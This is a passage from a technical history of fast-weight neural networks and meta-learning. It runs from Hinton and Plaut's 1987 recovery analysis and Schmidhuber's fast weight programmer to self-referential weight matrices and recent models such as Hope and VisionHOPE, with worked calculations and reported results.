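On average, then, retraining on one pair does not make another worse. Suppose there are n input units and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The product a · b counts the units that are on in both inputs, about n/4, and b · b counts those that are on in b, about n/2. The ratio is about 0.5, however many units there are.

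These contributions add up over the retrained pairs. If the network retrains on 50 of 100 pairs, each untrained pair receives 0.25 from each of the 50. Each retrained pair receives 1 from itself and 0.25 from each of the other 49. The expected improvement of an untrained pair, relative to a retrained one, is therefore

50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 12.5 / 13.25 ≈ 0.94

Hinton and Plaut found that this agreed well with their simulations of networks without hidden units. With only 10 pairs retrained, the same formula gives 2.5 / 3.25, or about 0.77. These figures are only a rough guide for the main experiment, which had a hidden layer.

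The ratio is much smaller if the inputs have a mean of zero, for example if each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The terms of a · b then mostly cancel, and the ratio falls to about 1/n. In a network with 1,000 inputs, retraining on one pair improves another only a thousandth as much. But larger networks can hold more pairs, which makes up for the loss. If a network with n inputs has learned n such pairs and retrains on half of them, a pair left out of the retraining still improves about a third as much as a retrained one, whatever n is. Overlap between inputs, which causes interference in an outer product memory, here spreads the repair from one pair to the others.

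### Other kinds of damage

The calculation treats the damage as random noise, but in the experiment it came from learning five new pairs. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, compared the two kinds of damage in a network of the same design, without fast weights. After damaging the network's memory of the original 100 pairs, they trained it on five further pairs unrelated to the old ones. When new learning had caused the damage, performance on the old pairs improved after the first sweep in 63% of 380 runs, but in fewer than half of the runs after the fifth sweep. When random noise of similar size had caused it, performance improved in 65% of the runs after the first sweep and in more than half throughout the 50 sweeps.

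Recovery can therefore begin without rehearsing any old pairs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, moving towards almost any target chosen independently of the damage undoes part of it along the way. However, Harvey and Stone counted only how often performance improved, not by how much, so their result does not show how much of the 1987 recovery came from this effect.

If weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting at random, relearning some pairs makes the others worse on average. Stone and Jupp (2008) proved this for linear networks in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* and confirmed it in simulations with 100 inputs and 100 pairs, half of which they retrained. In the two-weight example, halving the weights from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5) makes the output for pair B 1.5 too low, and retraining on A reduces this error to 0.5. But if pair A required −2 instead of 2, the same halving and retraining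 would increase B's error from 1.5 to 2.5. Averaged over the two cases, B's squared error rises from 2.25 to 3.25. This happens because shrinkage makes each output wrong in proportion to its own target, and for random targets those errors are unrelated to the overlap between the inputs.

If associations are stored only in decaying fast weights, rehearsing a few of them would presumably not bring back the rest, because the whole set shrinks towards zero. In Hinton and Plaut's experiment, the old knowledge was in the slow weights, and the correction decayed.

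Hinton and Plaut also predicted that people who learn two unrelated sets of associations at the same time, and later relearn one, will improve on the other. They knew of no well-controlled study of this, and warned that rehearsed answers might compete with the unrehearsed ones and hide the effect. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, partly forgot them, and relearned some. Their memory for the other letters improved too. Stone and Jupp note that other studies have not found such recovery, and that showing people part of a learned list often makes them worse at recalling the rest.

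Language models can also recover apparently lost knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's performance on an earlier task dropped within 150 steps of training on a new one. Attempts to recover the old task restored nearly 100% of its performance when made during those steps, and 96% when made at the end of the new training. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, investigated why such knowledge survives. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers resembled those of only one set. Recall of the other original set collapsed, then partly returned, although the model never saw that set again, and later declined slowly.

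In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift of the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift hides the facts but largely preserves the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts, the network's normalisation, which keeps the size of its activity constant, reverses the shift. The collapse depends on how much the inputs have in common. This resembles the difference between 0/1 and zero-mean inputs in 1987, since random 0/1 vectors also share a component. But the later recovery needs neither rehearsal nor fast weights.

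### What the fast weights contribute

Hinton and Plaut acknowledged that their analysis also applies to a network with a single set of weights. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had described the transfer effect in 1986 but had not analysed it. Fast weights make the recovery temporary, so the newer knowledge can return when they decay. However, the slow weights also learn from the same error during rehearsal. A short rehearsal changes them little, but a long one would restore the old pairs permanently, possibly at the expense of the new ones. Hinton and Plaut reported results only for the old pairs, not how well the five new pairs returned after the fast weights had decayed.

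The experiment also did not test the first use on Hinton and Plaut's list, because the recovery took repeated sweeps rather than a single presentation. Every change to the fast weights required a target output and a backward pass through the network, whereas the outer product rule needs only the two patterns it links.

The network also did not learn how to use its fast weights. Irie and Gershman point out that Hinton and Plaut merely gave the two sets of weights different learning rates under the same gradient descent. Hinton and Plaut set those rates and the decay by hand, and decided which pairs to rehearse and when. Training adjusted the slow weights to produce correct outputs, but did not reward them for making the fast weights more useful.

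## Schmidhuber's fast weight programmer, 1991 and 1992

In March 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, described a way to train one network to write the fast weights of another. Training adjusts the first network until its changes to the fast weights improve the second network's response to later inputs. After training, the first network continues to change the fast weights without the target outputs that Hinton and Plaut's network required.

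The method appeared in a technical report, a conference paper and a journal article. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) presents it as an answer to critics who had said that neural networks cannot bind variables, i.e. attach a value to a name for as long as a task requires. It cites von der Malsburg's 1981 report for the idea of dynamic links. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) calls the changing connections fast weights.

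### Two networks

The system consists of a slow net, S, and a fast net, F. Both are feedforward, so activity runs only from input to output and no unit carries its activity over to the next step. The system therefore retains information about earlier inputs only in F's weights.

At each time step t, F receives the input x(t) and computes its output y(t) with the fast weights left over from the previous step. S also receives x(t), and its output specifies a change Δw for every fast weight. Each fast weight w then takes its next value:

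w(t) = g(w(t−1), Δw(t))

The update function g must be differentiable because training S requires g's derivatives. At step 0, before the first regular step, the output of S sets the initial fast weights.

In the experiments, g added the change to the old weight and squashed the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

w(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−T (w(t−1) + Δw(t) − 0.5)))

where T sets the steepness of the squashing and was 10. This function has a large effect on how long a memory lasts. If S writes no further changes, a fast weight of 0.6 rises to 0.73, then to 0.91 and 0.98, and comes to rest at about 0.993. A weight of 0.4 falls in the same way and comes to rest at about 0.007. Each fast weight is therefore a switch with two stable positions, and it takes a change of about 0.49 to flip it in a single step. Smaller changes can flip it if they keep coming in the same direction, but only if they exceed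 about 0.18 per step.

A fast weight therefore keeps its value until S overwrites it, whereas memories fade with time under the decaying Hebbian rule and in Hinton and Plaut's network. This depends on the steep squashing, because with T at 4 or below, every fast weight would drift back to 0.5 and lose what it stored.

Schmidhuber interpreted the fast weights at any moment as temporary variable bindings, with F's input as the name of a variable and F's output as its current value. The same input can produce different outputs if S has changed the fast weights in between. Schmidhuber noted that Möller and Thrun had used essentially the same update equation in 1990, but without an exact gradient method for inputs and outputs that vary over time.

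The slow and fast nets can be of any size and have more than one layer. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) stresses that the original formulation allows a fast net of any architecture, whereas in linear transformers, which use the same principle, the slow and fast nets are both one-layer feedforward nets.

### One output per weight or one per unit

S has to specify a change for every fast weight, and Schmidhuber gave two ways to do this. The simpler one, the per-weight interface, provides S with one output unit for each fast weight. The activity of that unit is the change:

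Δw_ab = s_ab

for the connection from unit a to unit b. The number of outputs grows with the number of connections. If F is a single layer from 100 input units to 100 output units, S needs 10,000 outputs. If S also has 100 inputs, and they connect directly to its outputs, it has a million slow weights.

The per-unit interface provides S with one output for each unit of F that sends a fast connection and one for each unit that receives one. Schmidhuber called these two groups of outputs FROM and TO. The change to a connection is the product of the two outputs that belong to its ends:

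Δw_ab = s_a s_b

For the same 100-by-100 layer, S needs 200 outputs instead of 10,000, and 20,000 slow weights instead of a million. Schmidhuber allowed any differentiable function of s_a and s_b, and treated multiplication as a representative case.

Across all connections, these products form the outer product of the TO vector and the FROM vector. Apart from the squashing, this is the update rule of the associative memories of 1972, with FROM as the key and TO as the value. Kohonen and Anderson took the patterns as given, whereas here S is trained to generate both vectors. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes them as "self-invented activation patterns" and shows that this kind of fast weight programmer is formally equivalent to linear attention. Schmidhuber called the weight changes "Hebb-like", although the two activities in each product are those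 of output units of S, not of the units that the connection links.

The saving reduces flexibility, because a single outer product can't make an arbitrary set of changes. Von der Malsburg's binding problem illustrates this. Suppose F has one input unit for each jacket and one output unit for each pair of trousers, and S has to link the red jacket to the blue trousers and the green jacket to the brown ones. To make both links in one step, S has to activate the FROM outputs for both jackets and the TO outputs for both pairs of trousers. The products then strengthen all four connections, including the one from the red jacket to the brown trousers. S therefore needs two steps with the per-unit interface, one for each link, whereas the per-weight interface can write both links at once.

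### Training the slow net

The task supplies target outputs for F but none for S. A change S makes to the fast weights at one step may not affect F's output until many steps later. Training S therefore requires tracing each error in F's output back through the fast weights to the slow weights that produced them.

A slow weight u can affect the error E(t) at step t only through the fast weights, so the chain rule gives

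∂E(t)/∂u = Σ ∂E(t)/∂w(t−1) · ∂w(t−1)/∂u

with the sum running over all fast weights w. Ordinary backpropagation through F yields the first factor, which measures how the error would respond to a slightly different fast weight. The other factor measures how much that fast weight would differ if the slow weight had been slightly different from the start of the episode. Call it p. It depends on everything S has written so far, but one can compute it step by step:

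p(t) = (∂g/∂w) · p(t−1) + (∂g/∂Δw) · ∂Δw(t)/∂u

The first term is u's influence on the old fast weight, multiplied by the share that survives the update. The second term is u's influence on the change that S is making now, computed by backpropagation through S. With the per-unit interface, Δw is a product, so the product rule applies: ∂Δw/∂u = s_b ∂s_a/∂u + s_a ∂s_b/∂u. Gradient descent then changes u by −ε ∂E(t)/∂u.

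The computer carries the values of p forward along with the fast weights and never returns to earlier inputs, so training can continue on an endless stream with no marked episode boundaries. The gradient is exact only if the slow weights stay fixed during an episode and change at the end. Schmidhuber also changed them at every step, which works as long as the learning rate is small enough to avoid instability.

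The disadvantage is the amount of computation. There is one p for every combination of a fast weight and a slow weight, so the work at each step is proportional to |W_F| · |W_S|, the number of fast weights times the number of slow weights. In the 100-by-100 example, the computer has to update 10 billion values at every step with the per-weight interface and 200 million with the per-unit interface. Each value also links a connection in one net to a connection in the other, so no synapse could compute it from the activity of its own two cells. This makes the procedure an unlikely model of how a brain would learn to control its synapses.

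Schmidhuber therefore offered unfolding in time as an alternative, using the method Rumelhart and colleagues had described for recurrent networks. After a whole episode, the computer works backwards through it and adds up the error signals that reach the outputs of S. Each step takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the two nets, but the required storage grows with the length of the episode.

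That storage can be large for fast weights. Irie and Schmidhuber point out that a naive implementation keeps a copy of the whole fast weight matrix for each step, which comes to 10 million numbers for a 100-by-100 layer and 1,000 steps. If the update is a plain sum of outer products, without squashing, the backward pass can recover each previous matrix by subtracting the outer product added at that step, so it needs to hold only one matrix at a time.

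### The flip-flop

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments. In the first, the system received a randomly chosen event, A, B or C, at every step. F had to switch its single output on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A, and keep it off otherwise. For the sequence C, A, C, B, B, A, B, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Ronald Williams and David Zipser had used this task in 1989 to test a training method for recurrent networks.

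F had three input units, one per event, and therefore three fast weights. S had the same three inputs. Neither net had hidden units, and all the output units were linear. Since only one input is on at a time, F's output is the fast weight that belongs to the current event. One solution is for S to raise B's fast weight when A occurs and lower it when B occurs, leaving the other two near zero. F computes its output before S lowers B's weight, so the first B after an A produces a 1 and the next B produces a 0.

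The slow weights started at random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and Bergner never reset the networks during training. He counted the task as solved once F's error had stayed at or below 0.05 for 100 steps in a row. This took at most 300 steps with the per-weight interface and at most 800 with the per-unit interface. After training, B's input unit served as the address of a variable that recorded whether an A had occurred since the last B.

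The difference between 300 and 800 is weak evidence about the two interfaces, because the learning rates differed (1.0 and 0.5) and Schmidhuber gave a single figure for each, with no spread over repeated runs. A slower start with the per-unit interface is still plausible, because it multiplies pairs of outputs. If the outputs are initially no larger than 0.1, their products are no larger than 0.01, and the error signal reaching each output is multiplied by the other output. The per-unit interface also had no advantage in a net of this size, where it needs four outputs (three FROM and one TO) instead of three.

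### The parked car

The other experiment was closer to variable binding. A car owner drives around, parks in one of three slots, does other things and later has to remember where the car is. F had one input unit, which stood for the question "where is my car?", and three output units, one for each slot, so there were again three fast weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃. When the input unit is on, F's three outputs equal these weights.

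S had six inputs. Three were slot detectors, which were on only for the step when the owner noticed the slot. The other three switched on and off at random, as distractions. The owner had a 25% chance of stopping at each step of driving, and the business had a 25% chance of ending at each step. The question came at random steps.

A short episode shows what S has to do. Suppose its slow weights make each slot detector add 1 to its own slot's fast weight and subtract 1 from the other two, while the distracting inputs have no effect. These weights are chosen by hand, but training could find similar ones. The car was last in slot 3.

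| Step | Event | Change written by S | w₁, w₂, w₃ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving | 0, 0, 0 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.993 |
| 2 | The owner parks in slot 2 | −1, +1, −1 | 0.000, 0.994, 0.006 |
| 3 | Business | 0, 0, 0 | 0.007, 0.993, 0.007 |
| 4 | The question comes | 0, 0, 0 | 0.007, 0.993, 0.007 |

At step 4, F uses the fast weights left by step 3 and outputs 0.007, 0.993 and 0.007, against targets of 0, 1 and 0. The output would be the same after 50 steps of business, because the three fast weights would not change during those steps.

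S receives no information about the current fast weights, so it can't clear only w₃, the weight for the slot where the car was last parked. Instead, it adds 1 to w₂ and subtracts 1 from both w₁ and w₃, and the squashing function keeps w₁ from falling below zero. Plain addition would change the weights from 0, 0 and 1 to −1, 1 and 0, and parking in slot 2 a second time would give −2, 2 and −1. Parisi's limit on synaptic strength had an effect similar to that of the squashing function.

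Training has to find such slow weights starting from small random ones. Suppose the connection from the second slot detector to the output for w₂ is still 0.1. When the owner parks in slot 2, w₂ rises only from 0.007 to 0.019. If the question comes at the next step, the output for slot 2 is 0.019 when it should be 1. The error derivative is about −0.98 and the carried-forward derivative p is 0.19, so with the learning rate of 0.02 that Bergner used, the slow weight rises by about 0.004. If one step of business comes in between, w₂ falls back to 0.008, p shrinks to 0.015, and the slow weight rises by only 0.0003.

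In the 1991 experiments, a settled fast weight thus passed on only about 7% of the learning signal at each idle step. The steep squashing that holds a memory in place also prevents later errors from reaching the step at which S wrote it. Irie and Schmidhuber list good gradient flow among the advantages of fast weight programmers, but they attribute it to the additive update, which as a plain sum carries p forward undiminished.

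The system learned anyway, presumably because many of the delays were short. The owner's business took no time in a quarter of cases and three steps on average. What S learns from short delays also works for long ones, because a switch that has flipped stays flipped. With the per-weight interface, the system solved the task within 6,000 steps, enough for the owner to park about 800 times, by the same criterion as before. As Schmidhuber had expected, S learned to use strong temporary links to bind the right slot to the question.

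### What such small nets can show

In the flip-flop experiment, S had nine slow weights with the per-weight interface and twelve with the per-unit interface. In the car experiment it had 18 (not counting any bias weights). A person can work out suitable values for these weights in a few minutes. The experiments showed that gradient descent can find them too, despite distracting inputs and errors that occur some steps after the decisive write, without anyone specifying which events to store or where.

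Neither experiment tested capacity. The car task has a single key, the question unit, and the flip-flop task has three keys that are orthogonal because only one input is on at a time, so interference could not occur in either. The main weakness of the per-unit interface could not appear either. When F has only one input unit or only one output unit, the outer product can produce any set of weight changes, so the problem with the two jackets never arises. Schmidhuber also did not train a recurrent network on the same tasks for comparison.

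Schmidhuber concluded that two feedforward nets can solve tasks that people had thought only recurrent networks could solve. Each net is feedforward on its own, but the whole system is recurrent because each fast weight depends on its own previous value. Schmidhuber placed the system in the same general class as conventional recurrent networks. Every member of this class has one trainable function that changes a memory and another that retrieves information from it, and both can be trained with the chain rule.

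A modern re-implementation, cybertronai's *fast-weights-unknown-delay*, uses longer delays and a somewhat larger slow net, with 917 trainable parameters. The network receives a four-bit pattern, then 5 to 30 random distractor patterns, and finally a signal to recall the first pattern. The slow net has no recurrent connections, so only the fast weights can store the pattern. All ten training runs, each from a different random start, ended with every bit recalled correctly. One of the trained networks was also correct for every delay up to 60 steps, twice the longest delay in its training.

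Unlike in Schmidhuber's design, the fast weights are a plain sum of outer products, with no squashing, and S also produces a query for reading and a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales each write. After training, the gate was at about 0.9 for the pattern to be stored and near 0.1 for the distractions. S had therefore learned to protect the memory by writing little during distractions, whereas in the 1991 system the switches could also resist small changes. This network only had to recall one pattern per episode, so the results don't show how well it would keep several patterns separate.

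### More weights than units

Schmidhuber's practical motive was storage, as it was for Ba and colleagues in 2016. Most networks have many more weights than units, and a single weight may be enough to hold one item. He described this as a potential for efficiency, but the experiments did not demonstrate it. The flip-flop system used three fast weights to remember one yes-or-no fact, which a recurrent network could keep in a single unit.

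The advantage could only become visible in larger networks, where the computation needed for training becomes an obstacle. *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (Schmidhuber, 1993) addressed this with a fully recurrent version. A conventional recurrent network with 100 units has 10,000 recurrent weights to learn and 100 activities that change from step to step, or 100 learned parameters for each changing variable. The network can use the changing variables as short-term memory, but the computation needed to train it depends on the learned parameters.

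Fast weights improve this ratio. Suppose the same 100 units also feed 200 outputs, which act as FROM and TO vectors for a 100-by-100 matrix of fast weights. This adds 20,000 slow weights, for a total of 30,000, but it also raises the number of changing variables from 100 to about 10,000. The ratio therefore falls from 100 to about 3. By the same calculation, the ratio for a network with 1,000 units falls from 1,000 to about 3, so the gain grows with the size of the network.

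In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) summarised the change as going from H temporal variables to H², where H is the number of hidden units. He described the network as learning to control "internal spotlights of attention" that determine which parts of its fast memory it rewrites. The recurrent version has two kinds of short-term memory, because both its activity and its fast weights persist from one time step to the next.

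However, the number of variables overstates how much the network can store quickly. Each step writes one outer product, which 200 numbers fully determine. The network would need at least 100 steps to set all 10,000 fast weights to arbitrary values. It can also recall at most 100 pairs exactly, for the same reason as the memories of 1972. The slow weights still stayed fixed after training, unlike those in the self-referential weight matrix that Schmidhuber proposed in the same year.

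## Networks that learn their own update rule

In the 1991 fast weight programmer, the slow net learned what to write, but Schmidhuber chose the update rule himself, and the slow weights stayed fixed after training. Other systems learn the update rule too, or let a network change all of its weights. This work belongs to meta-learning, which Irie and Gershman define as using experience of learning to acquire or improve the ability to learn.

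Meta-learning has two loops. The inner loop learns a single task, such as telling five unfamiliar letters apart from one example of each. The outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts whatever the inner loop relies on, so that the inner loop does better on later tasks. In the experiment with the parked car, the inner loop wrote the current slot into the fast weights, and the outer loop was the gradient descent that trained the slow net.

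An outer loop can learn what the inner loop writes, the rule it uses to write, or the weights it starts from. Fast weight programmers mostly learn what to write. In *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets*, Irie, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2022) built versions with three different rules: a Hebbian rule, Oja's rule (a Hebbian rule with a correction for stability) and the delta rule, which writes only the difference between a new value and what the key already returns. In all three, the slow net generates the keys, values and learning rates, but a person chose the formula that combines them. The distinction between learning what to write and learning the rule is not sharp, because the slow net can in effect switch the rule off by setting the learning rate to zero.

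### Learned rules, starting points and plasticity

Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed in 1991 to learn the formula itself. They treated the change in a synapse as a function of quantities available at that synapse, with a few adjustable parameters that all synapses share. An invented example, for input activity x, output activity y and weight w, is

Δw = θ₁ x y + θ₂ w + θ₃ y² w

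Setting θ = (1, 0, 0) gives the Hebbian rule. Changing θ₂ to −0.1 adds decay, and θ = (1, 0, −1) gives Oja's rule. The outer loop uses gradient descent or a genetic algorithm to search for the θ that makes a network learn best. In early experiments, this method found rules that reproduced simple forms of classical conditioning and others that learned small Boolean functions.

An update rule with so few parameters can only be simple. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2021) describes a much larger version, in which a tiny LSTM replaces each weight. The system can carry out backpropagation using only forward passes. Outer training also produced learning algorithms that differ from backpropagation and still work on datasets unlike those used in training.

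In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell removed weight changes from the inner loop. They trained an LSTM on examples from many different functions, giving it at each step a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. They then froze the weights, so the network could store what it learned about a new function only in its activity. The frozen network learned new quadratic functions from examples faster than backpropagation did. This is in-context learning, which language models also do when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

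Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, learns a model's initial weights. Its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent on a single task, and its outer loop adjusts the initial weights so that a few inner steps are enough to learn a task. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its error is ½w² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. The total error is lowest at w = 2, where it is 3. From there, one inner step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes the weight to 1 on task A and to 3 on task B, which leaves an error of 0.5 on A and zero on B. At w = 0 the total error is 9, but one step from there brings the error on each task to zero. The outer loop would therefore move the initial weight toward 0.

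*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) lists MAML's accuracy on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, as 98.7% with five classes and one example of each. Guessing among five classes would give 20%.

In 2018 Thomas Miconi, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune trained the plasticity of each connection. The effective weight is w + αH, where H is a running Hebbian record of how often the two units have been active together. Gradient descent sets w and α in the outer loop, and only H changes in the inner loop. As in Hinton and Plaut's network, each weight is the sum of a slow part and a fast part, but here training determines how much each connection can change. The trained networks could memorise photographs that were not in their training data and reconstruct them from incomplete versions, which comparable networks without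 plasticity failed to do. However, the rule that updates H is fixed, and Irie and colleagues point out that its keys and values can only be the layer's own inputs and outputs.

### The self-referential weight matrix of 1993

The learning procedure in each of these systems stays fixed once the outer loop has finished. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) described a recurrent network that could also change its learning procedure, because it could read and modify all of its own weights.

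The network cannot have one output unit for each connection, since every added unit brings new connections with it. Schmidhuber instead gave each connection a binary address. For n connections, an address needs about log₂ n digits, and the same number of units can express it. One group of units, the analysing units, outputs the address of a weight to read, and the value of that weight then appears on a special input unit. A second group, the modifying units, outputs the address of a weight to change, while one further unit outputs the amount Δ to add:

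w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) g(‖address of w − mod(t)‖²)

Here mod(t) is the pattern across the modifying units, and the function g equals 1 when the two addresses match and is close to zero otherwise. The network receives its errors on the task through other input units.

A network with 8 input units and 24 others, in which every unit connects to each of the 24, has 32 × 24 = 768 connections and needs addresses of ten binary digits. Reading and modifying take up 21 of the 24 units, which leaves three for the task. This share shrinks as networks grow, because addresses for a million connections need only 20 digits. The connections to the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change the way it changes its weights, then change that, and so on.

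The outer loop is gradient descent on the initial weights. It minimises the total error over a sequence, during which the network can change its weights in any way it has learned to.

Training such a network takes a lot of computation. The number of operations per step grows as n² log n, which is about 6 million for the 768 connections and about 20 trillion for a million. If g has a narrow peak, the network can change only one weight per step, so rewriting the whole matrix once would take 768 steps. Schmidhuber allowed for this by holding each input constant for several steps. He also expected many local minima, in which gradient descent gets stuck. The addressing probably makes this worse, because a narrow g is almost flat away from its peak, so the gradient gives little information about which other address would have been better.

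Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and reported no results. In *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993), he compared it with the brain. He wrote that he could not tell each of his synapses to take a certain value, but could influence them indirectly by creating keys and entries for his brain to associate. The practical version, which followed 29 years later, uses keys and values instead of addresses.

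### One matrix with its own keys and values

The version by Irie and colleagues starts from the DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer that uses the delta rule. In the DeltaNet, a fixed slow matrix produces the key, value, query and learning rate, and a second matrix stores the results. One could make the slow matrix adaptive by adding another programmer above it, but the topmost programmer would always have fixed weights. Irie and colleagues therefore merged all the levels into one matrix W. At each step, W first turns the input x into an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β:

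y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

where φ is typically the softmax, as in attention. W then looks up what it currently returns for the key, and what it returns for the query:

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

Finally, the delta rule replaces part of the first answer with the second:

W ← W + σ(β) (v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ

where σ squeezes β into the range from 0 to 1.

With two inputs and one output, W has two columns and six rows, one for y, two for k, two for q and one for β. If φ(k) is (1, 0), φ(q) is (0, 1) and σ(β) is 0.5, then v̄ is the first column of W, v is the second, and the update moves the first column halfway towards the second. If the row for y was (2, 6), it becomes (4, 6). The first entry in each of the rows for k, q and β also moves halfway towards the second, so the same input will now produce a different key, query and learning rate, and hence a different update.

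Each step changes many weights, not just one as in the 1993 version. In practice the matrix produces four learning rates, one each for the sets of rows that produce y, q, k and β.

### What the self-modifying matrix achieved

Irie and colleagues first tested the matrix on new image classes. They gave it a few labelled images from five classes and then had it classify another image. The table gives the accuracy in percent, including that of the HyperTransformer, which was designed specifically for such tasks.

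| System | Omniglot, 1 example per class | Mini-ImageNet photographs, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet photographs, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix | 97.4 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| DeltaNet | 97.2 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| MAML | 98.7 | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| HyperTransformer | 96.2 | 53.8 | 67.1 |

The matrix did about as well as the DeltaNet, so merging the slow and fast weights made little difference here. Irie and colleagues had expected self-reference to matter more when the task changes, because the DeltaNet uses the same slow weights to generate its updates for every task.

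In the second experiment, the matrix and the DeltaNet each received a stream of Omniglot characters that switched without warning to Mini-ImageNet photographs, with each correct label arriving one step late. On the characters, the matrix reached 92.3% accuracy and the DeltaNet 92.2%. On the photographs, the figures were 53.3% and 50.4%, and for the tenth photograph of each class they were 58.0% and 54.8%. Both systems were difficult to train. In many configurations, they learned only that when a new class appeared, they should guess a label that had not yet come up, and they made little use of the feedback.

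The third experiment trained a single agent on six video games at once and tested it on new levels. The self-referential matrix scored 20.0 on a normalised scale, the DeltaNet 18.6, an LSTM 15.7 and the same matrix without self-modification 15.3. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 1.9, so the lead over the DeltaNet is uncertain, but the lead over the systems without fast weights is more convincing. On one game, Bigfish, an agent without self-modification scored 15.8 when trained on that game alone but only 4.7 when trained on all six. With self-modification, the agent trained on all six scored 9.0.

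Resetting the weight changes at regular intervals during a game lowered the overall score to 16.1, so the agent depended on changes that built up over a long time. However, the learning rates it generated stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, so the matrix made little use of its ability to write strongly at some steps and not at all at others.

### Learned update rules in 2025 and 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces a line from the 1993 matrix to 2025 networks that meta-learn algorithms for continual learning, which means learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) applied self-modification to language models. They object that a transformer maps words to keys and values with matrices that stay fixed after training, however unusual the text. In their model, Hope, separate small networks produce the key,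 the value, the learning rate and a retention factor, which sets how much of the old memory survives each update. All of these networks change as the model reads, and each generates its own update target. Only the map that produces queries stays fixed.

Strict self-modification is slow to train because each update needs the result of the one before. Hope therefore divides the text into chunks and computes all keys, values and learning rates within a chunk using the networks' state at the start of that chunk. This allows the computation to run in parallel, but it means the update rule is always slightly out of date.

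With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for Titans. Titans is a related model whose memory also changes during reading, but its key and value maps stay fixed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of self-modification, because Hope also has a chain of additional memories that change at different speeds. In a separate test, removing those memories lowered Hope's accuracy on reasoning tasks from 58.1% to 57.3%. Removing the adaptive key map lowered it to 56.9%, and removing the adaptive value map lowered it to 55.1%.

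Behrouz and colleagues also compared Hope with the self-referential weight matrix of 2022 on artificial languages. One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Both systems were always correct, even on strings longer than those in training, where the DeltaNet scored only 10.1%. An ordinary LSTM was also always correct, so the task does not require self-reference. Hope's advantage over the LSTM and the 2022 matrix is that it can be trained in parallel.

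In *VisionHOPE*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to images and measured more directly how much self-modification helps. Their network reads an image in four directions and updates five memories as it reads: one for content and one each for keys, values, learning rate and retention. One version classified 82.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.7% when only the content memory changed within each image and the other four, which define the update rule, stayed fixed.

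The feedback also makes such a system unstable, because an update that enlarges the memories may make the next update larger still. Peng and colleagues prevent this by limiting the step size. When the retention factor is 0.9, the part of the update that a memory generates for itself can have a strength of at most 0.1, so the two add up to at most 1 and the memories cannot grow. Without this limit, training broke down early.

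### The outer learner that remains

The self-referential systems of 1993, 2022, 2025 and 2026 still rely on a hand-designed outer learner, gradient descent, to train their starting state, even though each network can change all its weights, including those that govern the changes. Schmidhuber conceded this limit from the beginning: "There is no way of making everything adaptive". Something outside the system, which the system cannot alter, must favour changes that lead to better results. His network also discarded its final weights after each training sequence, so its improvements to itself survived only if gradient descent built them into the initial weights.

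The equations of 2022 show how much depends on those initial weights. Since v and v̄ are both readings of W, the update amounts to multiplying the old matrix by another one:

W ← W (I + σ(β) (φ(q) − φ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves W unchanged. The input affects which columns of W the update mixes and in what proportions, but every new column is a combination of old ones. With four learning rates, this applies separately to the rows behind y, q, k and β. A matrix that started at zero would stay at zero, whereas the DeltaNet's fast weights normally do start there, because its slow weights supply the content. VisionHOPE's memories have the same property. Its four reading directions each have their own trained starting memories, and making them share one set reduced accuracy by 0.3 points, half as much as switching off the changes to the rule.

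Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, argue more generally that a sufficiently large recurrent network with fixed weights can reproduce a self-referential network's outputs for every input sequence. It does this by keeping a copy of that network's weights in its activity and calculating each change to them. Self-reference therefore adds nothing to what a network can represent in principle if gradient descent sets the initial values in both cases. It may still make a good solution easier to find or reduce the computation needed to run it.

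Kirsch and Schmidhuber then removed gradient descent altogether. They started with random weights, let the network modify itself, and stored the resulting versions. Versions that earned more reward ran more often and so produced more descendants. Similarly, Schmidhuber had suggested in 1993 testing the final weights of a sequence against the best so far and keeping the better set.

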